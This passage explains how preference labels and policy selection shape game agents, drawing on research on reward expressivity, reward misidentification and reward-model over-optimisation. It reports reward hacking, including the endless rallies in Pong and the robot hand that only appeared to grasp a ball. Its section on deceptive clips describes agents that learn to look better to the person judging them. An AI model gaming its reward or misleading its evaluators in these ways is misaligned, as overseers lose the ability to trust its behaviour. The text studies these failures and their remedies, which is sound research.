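This is an example of a more general problem, because some preferences don't correspond to any reward function. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which ones do. The *reward hypothesis* is the claim that any goal can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a reward. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between playthroughs, including gambles in which chance decides the playthrough. They then prove that a reward depending only on the current moment can express these preferences if, and only if, five conditions hold:

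- *Completeness:* the designer can compare any two options, even if only to call them equally good.
- *Transitivity:* a designer who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- *Independence:* a designer who prefers A to B still does so when both come with the same chance of getting C instead.
- *Continuity:* if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
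- *Temporal γ-indifference:* adding the same opening moment to two playthroughs can shrink the difference in their value, but can't reverse it.

In symbols, the last condition is:

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

Here u is the value of a playthrough to the designer, t·A is playthrough A with the moment t added at the start, and γ(t) is a number from 0 to 1. If γ is always 1, the value of a playthrough is the sum of its rewards, and the order of its moments makes no difference.

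#### Preferences that break the conditions

Completeness may be too strong a requirement for a designer's preferences. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) points out that people may have no common scale for some experiences, such as a walk on the beach and eating breakfast. A designer may likewise have no common scale for a funny Mario and a skilful one. A labeller can answer "can't tell", but the reward model still scores both clips, so training may favour one even though the designer favoured neither.

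A minimum standard can make a designer's preferences violate independence. Suppose a designer wants the most cautious Mario who finishes at least 80% of levels. Mario A scores 5 for caution and finishes 80%, while Mario B scores 8 but finishes 70%, so the designer prefers A. Then suppose a coin toss before each level decides whether the chosen Mario or a reckless one plays, and the reckless Mario scores 2 and finishes every level. With A, the averages are 3.5 for caution and 90% of levels finished. With B, they are 5 and 85%. Both mixtures meet the standard, so the designer prefers the one with B. The performance floor that Aytemiz and colleagues gave designers is a similar requirement.

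If an outcome must never happen, such as the death of a patient in Wirth and colleagues' example, the designer would reject any gamble that includes it, which violates continuity.

For playstyles, the condition on time may matter most, because a designer may want Mario to be consistent. Suppose he meets two enemies and can either wait or rush each time. The designer would accept a Mario who waits twice or one who rushes twice, but not one who switches. Let w₁ and w₂ be the rewards for waiting at the first and second enemy, and f₁ and f₂ the rewards for rushing. The designer's labels then require:

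w₁ + w₂ > w₁ + f₂, so w₂ > f₂

f₁ + f₂ > f₁ + w₂, so f₂ > w₂

Preference labels can conflict and cancel each other out even when the designer labels every pair correctly. With interactive selection, the designer could instead pick one of the consistent Mario agents.

#### How much this matters in practice

An engineer can solve the consistency problem by adding what Mario did at the first enemy to the reward model's inputs. Any preferences that meet the first four conditions can be represented by a reward that depends on everything that has happened so far. The reward at each moment is the value that moment adds to the playthrough, so a kick can earn more if a stomp came before it. However, calculating this reward may require remembering the whole playthrough.

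Bowling and colleagues also extend their result to cases where a designer watches and a separate agent learns. The reward can then depend on things that only the designer observes, such as a turtle withdrawing into its shell, but the agent may need that information to act correctly.

Abel and Ho (2026) state in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that every finite environment has some division of policies into good and bad that no reward on single moments can express. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) gives efficient algorithms that check whether a reward can express a given task and, if so, construct that reward. The algorithms require a finite environment that the designer knows precisely, which is unrealistic for a large game.

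These results weaken the case for labelling less than they seem to, because they concern rewards that rank every good policy above every bad one, and a designer usually needs only one good policy. If the designer in the example accepted only a Mario who waits twice, the contradiction would disappear.

Abel and Ho also list temporal logic, a richer way to write down a goal, which can express a sequence such as "first stomp on the turtle, then kick the shell". The developer who asked for this trick could describe it in one sentence, so an engineer could probably specify it directly. Labelling and selection are more useful for qualities like caution, which the designer can't describe as exactly.

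### Fitting the labels but missing the intent

Even when a suitable reward exists, the reward model may learn a different one that fits the labels almost as well. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, demonstrated this on three simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained a reward model on 52,326 labels from a program and tested it on new pairs of clips. They then trained one set of agents on the learned reward and another on the true reward:

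| Task | New labels predicted correctly | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in most clips, so the reward model learned to favour moving it further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. The model scored the resulting agents above those trained on the true reward, which rules out poor reinforcement learning as the cause of this behaviour. A high score for predicting labels is therefore weak evidence that a reward model captures the designer's intent precisely.

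*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a similar confusion in the game *CoinRun*. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

Too few labels can also keep an agent's behaviour from matching the designer's intent. In a simple grid world, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* found that rewards learned from people's labels often failed to produce near-optimal behaviour when the learning method was based on the assumption that people judge clips by total reward. Adding synthetic labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often, so human error was probably not the only cause.

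### Teaching an agent to keep to one route

Labels can be very precise when an agent already shows the desired behaviour some of the time. Jelley, Cao and colleagues tested this in *Bleeding Edge*, a team fighting game (*Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, 2024). On the map they used, players start at one of four points on a small island and leave by one of three jump pads, each of which launches them to a different part of the main island. The researchers wanted an agent that always used the same pad.

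The agent received only the picture on the screen, ten times a second, and controlled 12 buttons and two joysticks. Reaching a pad takes about ten seconds even for a very good player, and an agent pressing buttons at random never managed it. Jelley and colleagues therefore trained the agent in stages, much as developers train chatbots:

1. A network with 103 million parameters learned to imitate people from 9,875 hours of recorded play. In 1,000 test runs, it reached a pad 56% of the time and favoured the middle one, as human players do.
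2. The researchers fine-tuned it on 300 successful human runs, 100 for each pad. It now reached a pad 89% of the time and used all three more evenly.
3. The agent played 2,400 runs, of which 1,000 were for training the reward model and 1,400 for testing it. A program compared pairs of runs. It preferred the chosen pad to another pad, and another pad to none, and it used the shorter time to decide between runs with the same result.
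4. A reward model learned from these comparisons. It used the agent's own network to interpret the pictures and gave each run a single score.
5. Reinforcement learning trained the agent on that score for 9,600 runs, or about a day of play.

The long first stage was worthwhile. An agent that learned only from the 300 selected runs failed to reach a pad about 20% of the time, roughly twice as often as the agent that had also learned from the larger collection. When it missed a pad, it kept running into the wall behind the pad, while the other agent could sometimes turn around and try again.

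With only about 100 labelled comparisons, the reward model predicted more than 90% of the test comparisons correctly. Jelley and colleagues estimate that a person could label that many in under an hour. About 15 runs are enough to supply them, since every pair of runs gives a comparison. The largest set, with roughly 500,000 comparisons, used every pair among the 1,000 training runs.

All the reward models were good enough to make the agent choose the left pad consistently, although those with more labels generally worked better. The right pad should have been equally easy, but after a day of training the agent reached it only about 40% of the time. The problem was the fine-tuned agent's habits. Only 1% of its successful runs to the right pad began at the two starting points on the right, and from those points it almost never did what would have earned a high reward.

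Jelley and colleagues solved this by adding a step before reinforcement learning. They used the reward model to select the best 20% of the training runs, then trained the agent to imitate them. With this step and the largest set of labels, the final agents reached the chosen pad in nearly 100% of runs, whether it was on the left or the right. The added step is also a form of selection, but it uses a reward model instead of a person.

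Scoring a whole run at once also avoids the problem with the turtle shell trick, because the score can depend on the order of events. But the reward model can still learn the wrong thing. In one test, a reward model used a random transformation of each picture instead of the agent's network. For the right pad, its accuracy fell as it received more labels, eventually to about 20%, far worse than guessing. Jelley and colleagues suggest that it had learned to prefer short runs from the bottom-left starting point, where 84% of the successful runs to the right pad began.

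The main result is good evidence that labels can turn an occasional behaviour into a reliable one. Before the labels, the agent used the left pad in a little over 30% of runs. But a program gave all the labels. The goal was a place on the map, which is much easier to define than a style. Human players already used all three routes, so the labels didn't have to create a new behaviour.

Selection alone might also have worked. The researchers had 100 human runs to each pad and could have trained the agent to imitate only the runs to the left pad. They don't report a comparison with this approach, so it is unclear how much the labels and reinforcement learning added. In a workshop version of the paper, Jelley and colleagues also warn that each stage makes the agent's behaviour less varied, which can make the policy more brittle.

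### When the designer's intent changes

All these measures of precision assume that the designer's intent stays the same, but browsing changed what the MarioMix developers considered suitable for testing. If a developer starts out looking for a cautious Mario but chooses a slow, coin-collecting one, the bot is close to their final intent but not their original one. The survey came after the session, so the developers' answers could refer to either intent.

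One can see this as a gain in precision. The developer wanted to test a level, and a cautious Mario was only a first guess at how to do that. If the slow Mario tests the level better, choosing it brings the result closer to that aim. The developer may also have had no opinion about slow, coin-collecting Marios before seeing one. In that case, the clip added a new preference without changing any existing ones.

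One can also see it as a change of target. A designer using a library can only move towards behaviours it contains. A designer who can't get the turtle shell trick may settle for a Mario who stomps on turtles, and then report being satisfied. If every such change counted as a gain, a tool could appear precise only because its users had lowered their expectations.

The right view depends on what the designer can't give up. For a bot that tests levels, the purpose matters more than the style, and a studio could check whether the new bot finds more problems. The two MarioMix developers were making bots of this kind, which supports the more favourable view, but the study didn't measure how well their bots tested levels. For a character whose timidity is part of the story, a bold Mario would be a mistake even if the designer enjoyed watching him.

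A better study could test whether designers discovered a behaviour better than the one they first wanted or settled for what the library offered. Before using the tool, designers would describe the behaviour they wanted, and an expert would build a bot to match. Afterwards, the designers would compare that bot with the one they had chosen with the tool, without knowing which was which. They would have discovered something better if they preferred their own choice, and settled if they preferred the expert's bot.

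A designer who is still exploring is likely to get closer to their current intent with interactive selection than with preference labels, because a new pick replaces an old one more easily than new labels outweigh old ones. They can start labelling once they know what they want.

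## Which method holds up beyond the clips the person saw

With five segments to a level, a MarioMix clip lasts about five seconds, but the finished Mario may play for hours on levels the designer has never watched. His behaviour there can disappoint the designer for three reasons:

- *Reward hacking:* the policy exploits errors in the reward model.
- *Misleading clips:* the behaviour looks better in the clip than it really is.
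- *New situations:* the policy behaves well in the clip but badly in a situation the clip didn't show.

A policy can exploit errors in a reward model only if it trains on one, so this problem mainly affects preference labels. Misleading clips and new situations affect both methods.

### Endless rallies in Pong

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens when all the labels come at the start of training. In *Pong*, a player wins a point by getting the ball past the opponent and loses one by missing it. With early labels only, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events.

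A program labelled the clips in this test using the true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The researchers' explanation is that an agent meets different situations as it improves, and a reward model fitted to its early play captures only part of the true reward. An untrained *Pong* agent mostly misses the ball. The reward model can learn from clips of its play that missing is bad, but the clips contain few won points. The reward model then gives a policy that never misses nearly the highest possible score. In the real game that policy earns nothing, which is better than losing 21–0 but isn't what the designer wanted.

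Labels given during training can correct this. Once the agent can keep a rally going, a person can compare a clip of a rally with a clip of a won point, and the reward model learns that winning is better.

A cautious Mario could fail in the same way. If the designer labels only early clips, in which Mario keeps running into enemies, the reward model may learn only that enemies are bad. After enough training, Mario may stand at the start of the level, where there are no enemies.

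### When more training makes the agent worse

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that training on a reward model moves the policy towards behaviour that was rare or absent in the labelled data, where the reward model's scores are untested. *Over-optimisation* occurs when further training raises these scores but lowers the true quality of the behaviour.

#### The 2022 measurements

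The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), who studied language models that answer written prompts in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of a person and treated its scores as the true quality. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on most of these labels.

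The researchers then optimised answers against the smaller models, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the software keeps the highest-scoring one. With both methods, true quality rose at first and later fell, while the smaller models' scores kept rising.

They measured how far each policy had moved from the original with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. This is the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the new policy's behaviour, and its unit is the *nat*. A policy that always does what the original did 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or about 4.6 nats. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gain in true quality followed these curves:

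best-of-n: R = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R = d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors cancel it. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gain peaks at 1 when d is 2 (a divergence of 4 nats) and falls back to zero when d is 4 (16 nats). Beyond that, the answers are worse than the original model's.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their errors did less damage. With fewer than about 2,000 labels, the reward models were barely better than chance. That threshold doesn't apply to simulated robots, which learned well from 700 labels.

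#### What researchers know now

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, finds the same pattern across different training methods and model sizes. It says that true quality inevitably rises early and then declines under a broad class of methods like best-of-n. This is too strong as a general rule, because *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), which proves results of this kind, lists four possibilities: true quality can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start.

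Poor labels can make the decline start earlier. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment in which 25% of the labels were noisy and best-of-n got worse once n exceeded 16. Labellers can be more accurate than that on simple goals. In Kompatscher and colleagues' study, about 13% of people's pairwise choices contradicted the true reward.

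Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much improvement a given number of labels can support. Under their assumptions, no method can exceed this limit:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of labels, K is the divergence from the original policy, σ is the spread of true quality, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further from the original can't raise the limit. Each doubling of the labels raises the value of K at which this happens by at most 0.7 nats. If p is 1, going from 600 labels to 300,000 raises the limit by only 37%.

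Their experiments used a large reward model as the labeller, as in 2022. The best gain grew roughly as the square root of ln M, even when noise reversed a third of the labels. For the smallest reward model, the data were also consistent with growth as ln M, but clearly not with growth in proportion to M or its square root.

The theory may be too pessimistic for a game like Mario, because it assumes that the quality of each response is independent of the others, so a label on one response gives no information about a similar one. Clips of Mario are similar to each other, and a label on one pause before a jump should help the reward model score other pauses.

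### Clips that deceive the person

The robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball is a different kind of failure. The reward model had correctly learned what the person preferred, but the person had misread the picture. Gao and colleagues mention this case as an example of another source of over-optimisation, which they did not measure because their labels matched the true quality by definition.

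*When Your AIs Deceive You*, a summary of a theoretical paper, describes the general problem that an agent can learn to make its performance look better than it is if training rewards what looks good to a person. The paper also discusses a possible theoretical remedy, modelling what the person believes when they give a label.

More labels don't help if the person makes the same mistake each time, and may even make the reward model more confident in it. Several reward models trained on these labels would also agree with each other. The person needs to see something different, such as the lines that OpenAI added to help people judge depth. In a Mario clip, a bot that is waiting for an enemy may look just like one that is stuck against a pipe. A longer clip or a display of the buttons the bot is pressing would show the difference.

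A designer who picks from a library can misread a clip just as easily, but nobody trained the library's policies to impress that designer, so misleading clips appear only by accident. By contrast, training reinforced the robot hand's trick for as long as it earned a reward. Interactive evolution falls between these cases, because a policy that fools the designer in one round produces offspring for the next.

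### A few seconds is a small sample

When a designer picks a policy from a library, there is no learned reward for it to exploit. But the policy may have exploited a hand-written reward during training, and the designer can reject it for that only if the fault shows in the clip.

Rare faults usually don't show up in short clips. If Mario makes a fatal mistake about once a minute, at random moments, a five-second clip contains no fatal mistake 92% of the time. To be 95% confident that Mario makes fatal mistakes less than once a minute, the designer would have to watch three minutes of play without seeing one.

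#### Why the winner disappoints

Chance also affects which policy looks best. Suppose a designer watches one clip from each of 11 policies and picks the policy that looks best. The policies' true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Luck in the clips, such as an enemy that happens to walk away, varies just as much. If both follow a normal distribution, apparent quality has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1), or 1.41.

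The best of 11 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.59 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore looks 1.59 × 1.41 = 2.2 better than average. Gao and colleagues give a formula for how much of such an advantage is real, which in this case simplifies to:

true quality = apparent quality × V_true / (V_true + V_luck)

Both variances are 1, so half of the advantage is real, and the winner's true quality is about 1.1. That is still well above average, but the designer who watches that Mario again should expect a less impressive performance. Researchers call this drop the *winner's curse*.

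Watching more play reduces the problem, especially if the clips are varied. The table assumes that half the variance of luck comes from the stretch of level in the clip, which may happen to suit one playstyle:

| What the designer watches for each policy | How good the winner looks | How good it is |
|---|---|---|
| One clip | 2.24 | 1.12 |
| Four clips of the same stretch | 2.02 | 1.24 |
| Four clips from different levels | 1.77 | 1.42 |
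| Enough varied play to remove all luck | 1.59 | 1.59 |

Four clips of the same stretch average out the enemies' movements but not the effect of the stretch itself. A longer clip has the same weakness if Mario meets similar obstacles throughout.

A larger library makes the winning policy better, but it also widens the gap between how good that policy looks in the clips and how good it is. With one clip from each of 100 policies, the winner would look 3.5 better than average but would actually be 1.8 better.

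#### When a larger set backfires

In this example, choosing from more policies never lowers the winner's expected quality, because luck affects every policy equally. It can lower it if bad policies are also more erratic. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses this for questions with right and wrong answers. If scores vary more for wrong answers, most of the very highest scores may go to wrong answers.

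Suppose a library contains equal numbers of steady and erratic Marios. Clips of the steady ones average a score of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while clips of the erratic ones average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. Steady Marios make up 62% of the clips that score above 1, but erratic ones make up 94% of those that score above 4. A designer who searches thousands of clips for the most impressive five seconds will probably choose an erratic Mario. A designer who sees only 11 clips is much less likely to do so, because few of them would score above 4.

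### How hard each method pushes

Picking the best of a few policies changes behaviour much less than training on a reward model. Researchers often measure the change for best-of-n with this formula:

KL = ln n − (n − 1) / n

The formula for the divergence comes from ranking every possible behaviour from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A random behaviour is equally likely to fall anywhere on this scale. The best of n random behaviours has rank u with density n × uⁿ⁻¹, so the divergence is the average of ln(n × uⁿ⁻¹), which equals ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. For the best of n, the average of ln u is −1/n, so the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n.

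For 11 candidates the formula gives 1.49 nats. In the earlier over-optimisation example, where quality peaked at 4 nats, it would take about 150 candidates to reach the peak and about 24 million for the gain to fall back to zero. Choosing the best of 11 would provide 85% of the peak gain.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is an upper bound on the divergence rather than its exact value. The formula assumes n independent draws and is accurate only when the same behaviour is unlikely to come up twice. It grows without limit as the software draws more samples, but if a policy has just two equally likely behaviours, the true divergence can't exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

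The formula also doesn't fit a fixed library. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi designed each of MarioMix's 11 playstyles, so they are not random draws. Always picking the best one instead of choosing at random changes the outcome by ln 11, or 2.40 nats. In a proof about preference labels, Aouad and colleagues likewise use ln s as the limit for picking the top item from a set of s. The figure of 1.49 would apply if a training process had produced the 11 policies at random and the chosen one were compared with another random policy from that process.

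Reinforcement learning moves policies much further from their starting point than best-of-n does. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025), policies moved more than 200 nats. Best-of-n would need about 10⁸⁷ candidates to move that far, according to the formula.

This comparison exaggerates how much the methods differ in useful optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare methods, because a policy can change in many ways that affect neither the reward model's score nor the true quality. When they compared the methods at equal reward-model scores, the two curves looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak in true quality. Picking one of 11 policies is safer partly because it allows little optimisation, which also limits how much it can improve on the library.

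### Remedies

#### Fresh labels

Wolf and colleagues tested fresh labels over four rounds with small language models. In each round, a larger reward model labelled new answers from the latest policy, a smaller reward model learned from those labels, and the policy trained again. In the first round, true quality collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats. By the fourth round, true quality stayed positive even at large distances.

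The reward model did best when it was trained on the labels from every round. Restarting the policy from its original state each round also helped, because policies that continued from an over-optimised version often failed to recover. If Mario has learned to stand at the start of the level, an engineer should therefore go back to the version that could finish levels and train that one with the new labels.

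The gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained. This fits a prediction by Gao and colleagues that, under simplifying assumptions, splitting the training into k rounds with fresh labels adds β × d × ln k to the final quality. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds only as much as going from one to two.

#### Ensembles

Averaging several reward models can stop a policy from exploiting an error that only one of them makes, but models that learn from the same labels can make the same mistakes. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) cites evidence that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it.

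Wolf and colleagues averaged the reward models from successive rounds and found no significant advantage over using the newest one. Both the averaged ensemble and a more cautious version, which used the lowest score any model gave, improved with larger reward models. By the fourth round, both came close to a single model trained on all the labels. But an ensemble needs more computing because every model has to score every answer.

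#### Readable reward trees

An engineer can look for errors in a reward model directly if its structure is simple enough to read. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) replaced the usual neural network with a decision tree. Each branch checks a condition at the current moment, such as whether the agent is within a certain distance of its goal, and each end point gives a fixed reward. The software adds branches to fit the labels, then removes those that don't justify the extra complexity.

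In one test, 62 people compared recordings of a simulated car that had to reach a goal. The trained car sometimes reached the goal, but at other times made no attempt to. The reason was visible in the tree, which correctly gave the highest reward for being close to the goal but also penalised leaving a narrow corridor and rewarded facing away from the goal.

The car had started every recording facing right, so it reached goals on that side more easily. In most successful recordings it drove straight ahead, and the reward model learned to reward staying in the corridor, which was not part of the task. Bewley and Lecue suggest fixing this with more balanced recordings. But when a program labelled the same recordings, the resulting car succeeded, so the recordings can't be the whole explanation.

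The researchers also trained a simulated spacecraft to land, with one person labelling as it learned. When labelling stopped early, the learned reward tree rewarded the craft for being near the ground at any speed. The agent's score on the learned reward kept rising while its true performance fell, because it was crashing. In a second run, they spread the same number of labels over more of the training. The new tree penalised fast descents, and the craft landed softly.

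A tree is readable only if it uses features a person understands, such as height and speed. A tree for Mario could use the distance to the nearest enemy, but one that used individual pixels would be little clearer than a neural network. Reading a tree also doesn't show how a policy will exploit it. In a maze test, a rewarded area was slightly too large, and some agents stopped just short of the food they were supposed to reach.

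An engineer who starts with a hand-written reward may need to correct only a small part of it. Like *Residual Reward Models*, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) corrects such a reward with preference labels. It directs exploration towards the moments that may need correcting, because changing the reward at a few of them can be enough. For Mario, labels might remove the advantage of stopping before the first enemy and leave the rest of the reward unchanged.

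#### Review on new levels

Watching the chosen policy on new levels can expose all three failures. This is particularly useful for selection, because a policy is likely to look better than it is in the clips that got it chosen. In the example with 11 policies, the winner looks 2.2 better than average in the original clip, but a clip from a new level would on average show its true advantage of 1.1.

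A designer with 11 policies could watch one clip of each, keep the best three and compare those on a second level. This takes 14 clips instead of the 22 needed to watch every policy on both levels. If the designer then picks the policy that did best on the second level, that level has become part of the selection, and they need a third level to check the result.

The same review can limit over-optimisation in a policy trained on labels. An engineer can save copies of the policy throughout training, and the designer can watch them on new levels and pick the best. If true quality rose and then fell, the best copy will come from the middle of training, even though the reward model gives the last one the highest score.

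The new levels also have to differ in ways that could affect the agent's behaviour. The *Enduro* agent that learned to stay even with other cars became confused when the background changed, so reviewing it only in daylight would have been a poor test. For Mario, the designer should include enemies, gaps and scenery that did not appear in the original clips.
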